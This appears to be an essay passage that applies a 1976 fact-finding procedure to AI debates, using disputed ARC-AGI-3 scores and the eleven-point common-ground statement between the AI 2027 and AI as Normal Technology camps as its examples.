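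The procedure saves more time on narrow questions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. OpenAI said that the model had saturated the test, while the foundation treated the lower score as the one to compare with other models. Both scores are correct, and two case managers could settle in an afternoon what each one measures. The judges would then only have to decide how far a model's score should include the software that its maker supplies.

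The quickest product of the 1976 procedure was the list of facts that both sides accepted before the hearing. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* shows that such a list is possible for AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario in which AI transforms the world within about a decade. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, drafted a statement of what they shared, and the two groups revised it until they could all sign. Asterisk published the eleven-point statement that November.

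Both sides thought that AI would probably match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years, but that in 2029 it might still fail at booking a flight. They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous. The task force's judges would have struck out about half the points of agreement because they are policy recommendations, including audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. That half may be more useful to officials. The two sides agreed on a good deal of policy while their forecasts stayed decades apart, whereas Kantrowitz had assumed that people could agree on the facts and go on arguing about policy.

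In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find, partly because people committed to one view of the world have trouble understanding another. Both camps therefore said they would work on measurements to show which future was arriving. The list was published about four months after the workshop.
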